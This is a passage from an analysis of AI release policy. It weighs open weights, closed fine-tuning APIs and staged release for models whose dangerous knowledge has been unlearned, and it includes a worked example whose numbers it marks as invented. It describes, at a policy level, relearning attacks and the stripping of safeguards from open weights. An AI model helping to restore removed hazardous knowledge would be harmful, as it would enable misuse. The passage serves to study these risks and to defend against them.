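Moving to an open model would reduce safety because the closed provider could no longer screen the training data, test the tuned model or apply unlearning again. Malicious customers could move as easily as honest ones, so ending fine-tuning reduces misuse only to the extent that the closed model contains more knowledge than the open models they could use instead.

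Without fine-tuning APIs, outside researchers also could not test how easily a closed model relearns what its provider removed. Casper and colleagues note that several studies of tampering used such APIs. A provider could avoid some of these drawbacks by allowing fine-tuning only for approved customers, or only on models where it can safely repeat the unlearning.

### Staged release as a middle course

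In a staged release, the developer gives limited access, watches what people do, fixes problems and then widens access if the results are acceptable. In Seger and colleagues' version, the developer offers successively larger models through an API and studies how people use each one before releasing the next. If the developer has to add many safeguards along the way, that is a warning against publishing the weights, because users who have the weights could remove those safeguards.

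For an unlearned model, the stages might be:

1. The developer tests the model privately with relearning attacks.
2. It offers the model to the public through prompts alone.
3. It lets customers fine-tune the model on its servers and checks whether the removed knowledge returns.
4. It lets selected researchers download the weights and attack them.
5. It publishes the weights if the removal has held up.

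The fine-tuning stage could be especially informative. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using it to prepare for open release will usually want to leave the training data unrestricted, so that it can observe realistic misuse. Malicious users would then have little reason to disguise their data. The developer would also learn how often harmless training restores the knowledge, and could still discard a dangerous result.

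A restricted-access trial with no observed attacks would not prove that open release was safe, because an attacker who expected the weights to become public could wait for them. The developer therefore needs to run its own attacks at every stage instead of relying on those its customers happen to try.

Casper and colleagues also discuss technical ways to give partial access. A developer can split a model so that some layers run on the user's machine and the rest on its own servers. This slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden layers. Encryption could let people use a model without seeing its weights, but existing methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters.

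Staging a release takes time. NTIA cites an estimate that research on a model's social effects can take weeks, months or sometimes years. Seger and colleagues point out that competitors may win customers during the delay, unless regulation requires the whole industry to follow the same process. People who would benefit from the model also have to wait.

A delay is more useful if defenders get access before everyone else. In Commey's model, selected defenders have a period of $\tau$ years to deploy protections before public release. If they deploy at rate $\mu$ and adversaries find substitutes at rate $\lambda_S$, the chance that the defenders finish before both the adversaries and the release date is

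$$\frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda_S}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

In the baseline, defenders take about five months on average and adversaries about a year, and a one-year head start works about 70% of the time. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, the same head start works 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely would barely help. The developer therefore needs to know how fast defenders work before choosing the length of the delay.

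Staged release also needs a rule for when to stop. *Beyond the Binary* proposes opening a model only when there is credible evidence that developers and others can manage the risks, but it describes an industry without shared standards for such decisions. Without a rule, commercial pressure could turn each stage into a short delay before a release the developer had already decided on.

### A worked example with invented numbers

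A simple calculation shows how these considerations interact. **Every input below is invented**, and none is an estimate of real attacks.

Suppose 100 people try to misuse the same model for a task that needs the removed knowledge. Protections other than unlearning stop a share $b$ of the attempts. Among the rest, a share $q$ regain the knowledge, through training where the release mode allows it or through prompts. Unlearning then averts

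$$100\,(1-b)(1-q)$$

attempts. "Shallow" unlearning in the table mostly suppresses the knowledge, while "robust" unlearning makes it expensive to regain.

| Release mode | $b$ | $q$, shallow | $q$, robust | Averted by shallow unlearning | Averted by robust unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 0 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 5 | 60 |
| Closed weights with a fine-tuning API | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 7 | 9 |
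| Closed weights, prompts only | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

For open weights, $b$ is zero because attackers can switch off or remove the other protections. A provider with a fine-tuning API can stop most attempts before unlearning matters, and can also apply unlearning again, which lowers $q$. The prompt-only model has the strongest other protections and the lowest $q$, but unlearning stops the fewest attempts there because so few get past those protections.

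Making unlearning robust stops 55 more attempts when the weights are open, two more when attackers have a fine-tuning API, and 0.1 more when they can only send prompts. The methods are the same in each case, but the gain depends on how many attempts get past the other protections and on what attackers can do to the model.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the closed model's weights leak to all 100 attackers. They would then face the same conditions as with open weights. The expected number of attempts that unlearning averts becomes

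$$0.95 \times 1.8 + 0.05 \times 5 \approx 2.0$$

for shallow unlearning, and

$$0.95 \times 1.9 + 0.05 \times 60 \approx 4.8$$

for robust unlearning. More than half of the benefit of robust unlearning now comes from the unlikely leak. This assumes that no copy with the original knowledge leaks as well.

The same inputs give a rough value for ending fine-tuning by outside users. With shallow unlearning, three attempts succeed on the fine-tuning API and 0.2 on the prompt-only model, so ending fine-tuning is worthwhile only if the benefits lost are smaller than the harm from 2.8 successful attempts. With robust unlearning, that limit falls to the harm from 0.9 attempts.

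Next, compare closing the model without any unlearning to publishing it after robust removal. Ignoring leaks, two attempts get through when the model is closed and 40 when it is open. If $H$ is the average harm of an attempt that gets through and $C$ is the extra cost of closing the model, closing is the better choice only if

$$C < 38H$$

$C$ includes the lost research, privacy, local control and competition, minus what the developer saves by not removing the knowledge. If half the attackers already have an equally good open model, closing this one makes no difference to them, so the limit falls to $19H$.

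More generally, if a share $s$ of attackers have an equal substitute, closing is better when

$$C < 100\,(1-s)\left[q_{\text{open}} - (1-b_{\text{closed}})\right]H$$

The next table changes one input at a time. In the row with substitutes, it counts only the attempts that depend on this model.

| What changes | Get through if closed without unlearning | Get through if open after removal | Most that closing can be worth |
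|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 40 | $38H$ |
| Half of the attackers have an equal substitute | 1 | 20 | $19H$ |
| The closed weights have a 5% chance of leaking | 6.9 | 40 | $33.1H$ |
| Removal is shallow, so 95% regain the knowledge | 2 | 95 | $93H$ |
| Removal is better, so 10% regain it | 2 | 10 | $8H$ |
| Removal is nearly perfect, so 1% regain it | 2 | 1 | Open release is safer |
| Closed protections stop only 70% of attempts | 30 | 40 | $10H$ |
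| Closed protections stop only 50% of attempts | 50 | 40 | Open release is safer |

Without leaks, open release lets fewer attempts through than closed release only when $q_{\text{open}}$ is below $1-b_{\text{closed}}$. With the original closed protections, robust removal would have to stop more than 98% of attackers for open release to do better. If removal stopped only 60%, the closed protections would have to stop fewer than 60%. Either would differ greatly from the starting assumptions, so closing the model usually prevents more misuse in this example.

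Whether the benefits of closing a model outweigh the drawbacks is much less certain. When better removal lowers $q_{\text{open}}$ from 0.40 to 0.10, the maximum value of closing falls by almost four fifths. If 95% of attackers had an equal substitute instead, that maximum would fall from $38H$ to $1.9H$. The value also depends on $H$, which could be enormous for a biological weapon and fairly small for a minor computer intrusion. A developer might reasonably close one model because of its biology knowledge and publish another that contains only some hacking techniques.

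The example also fixes the number of attempts at 100, although open release might attract people who would never open an account with a provider. If it drew 200 attempts, 80 would get through after robust removal. The attackers who overcame the removal would probably be the most skilled, so they might also do more harm than average. But open models might also help defenders prevent attacks, and closing them would lose that benefit.

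Commey's model includes these benefits to defenders, and its results also depend heavily on the inputs. Across 2,048 combinations of illustrative inputs, open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6%, early access for defenders followed by public release in 31.3%, permanent controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. When Commey widened the range of inputs, controlled access rose to 32.3% and safeguarded open weights fell to 33.4%. These are shares of the input combinations tested, not probabilities that each policy is right.
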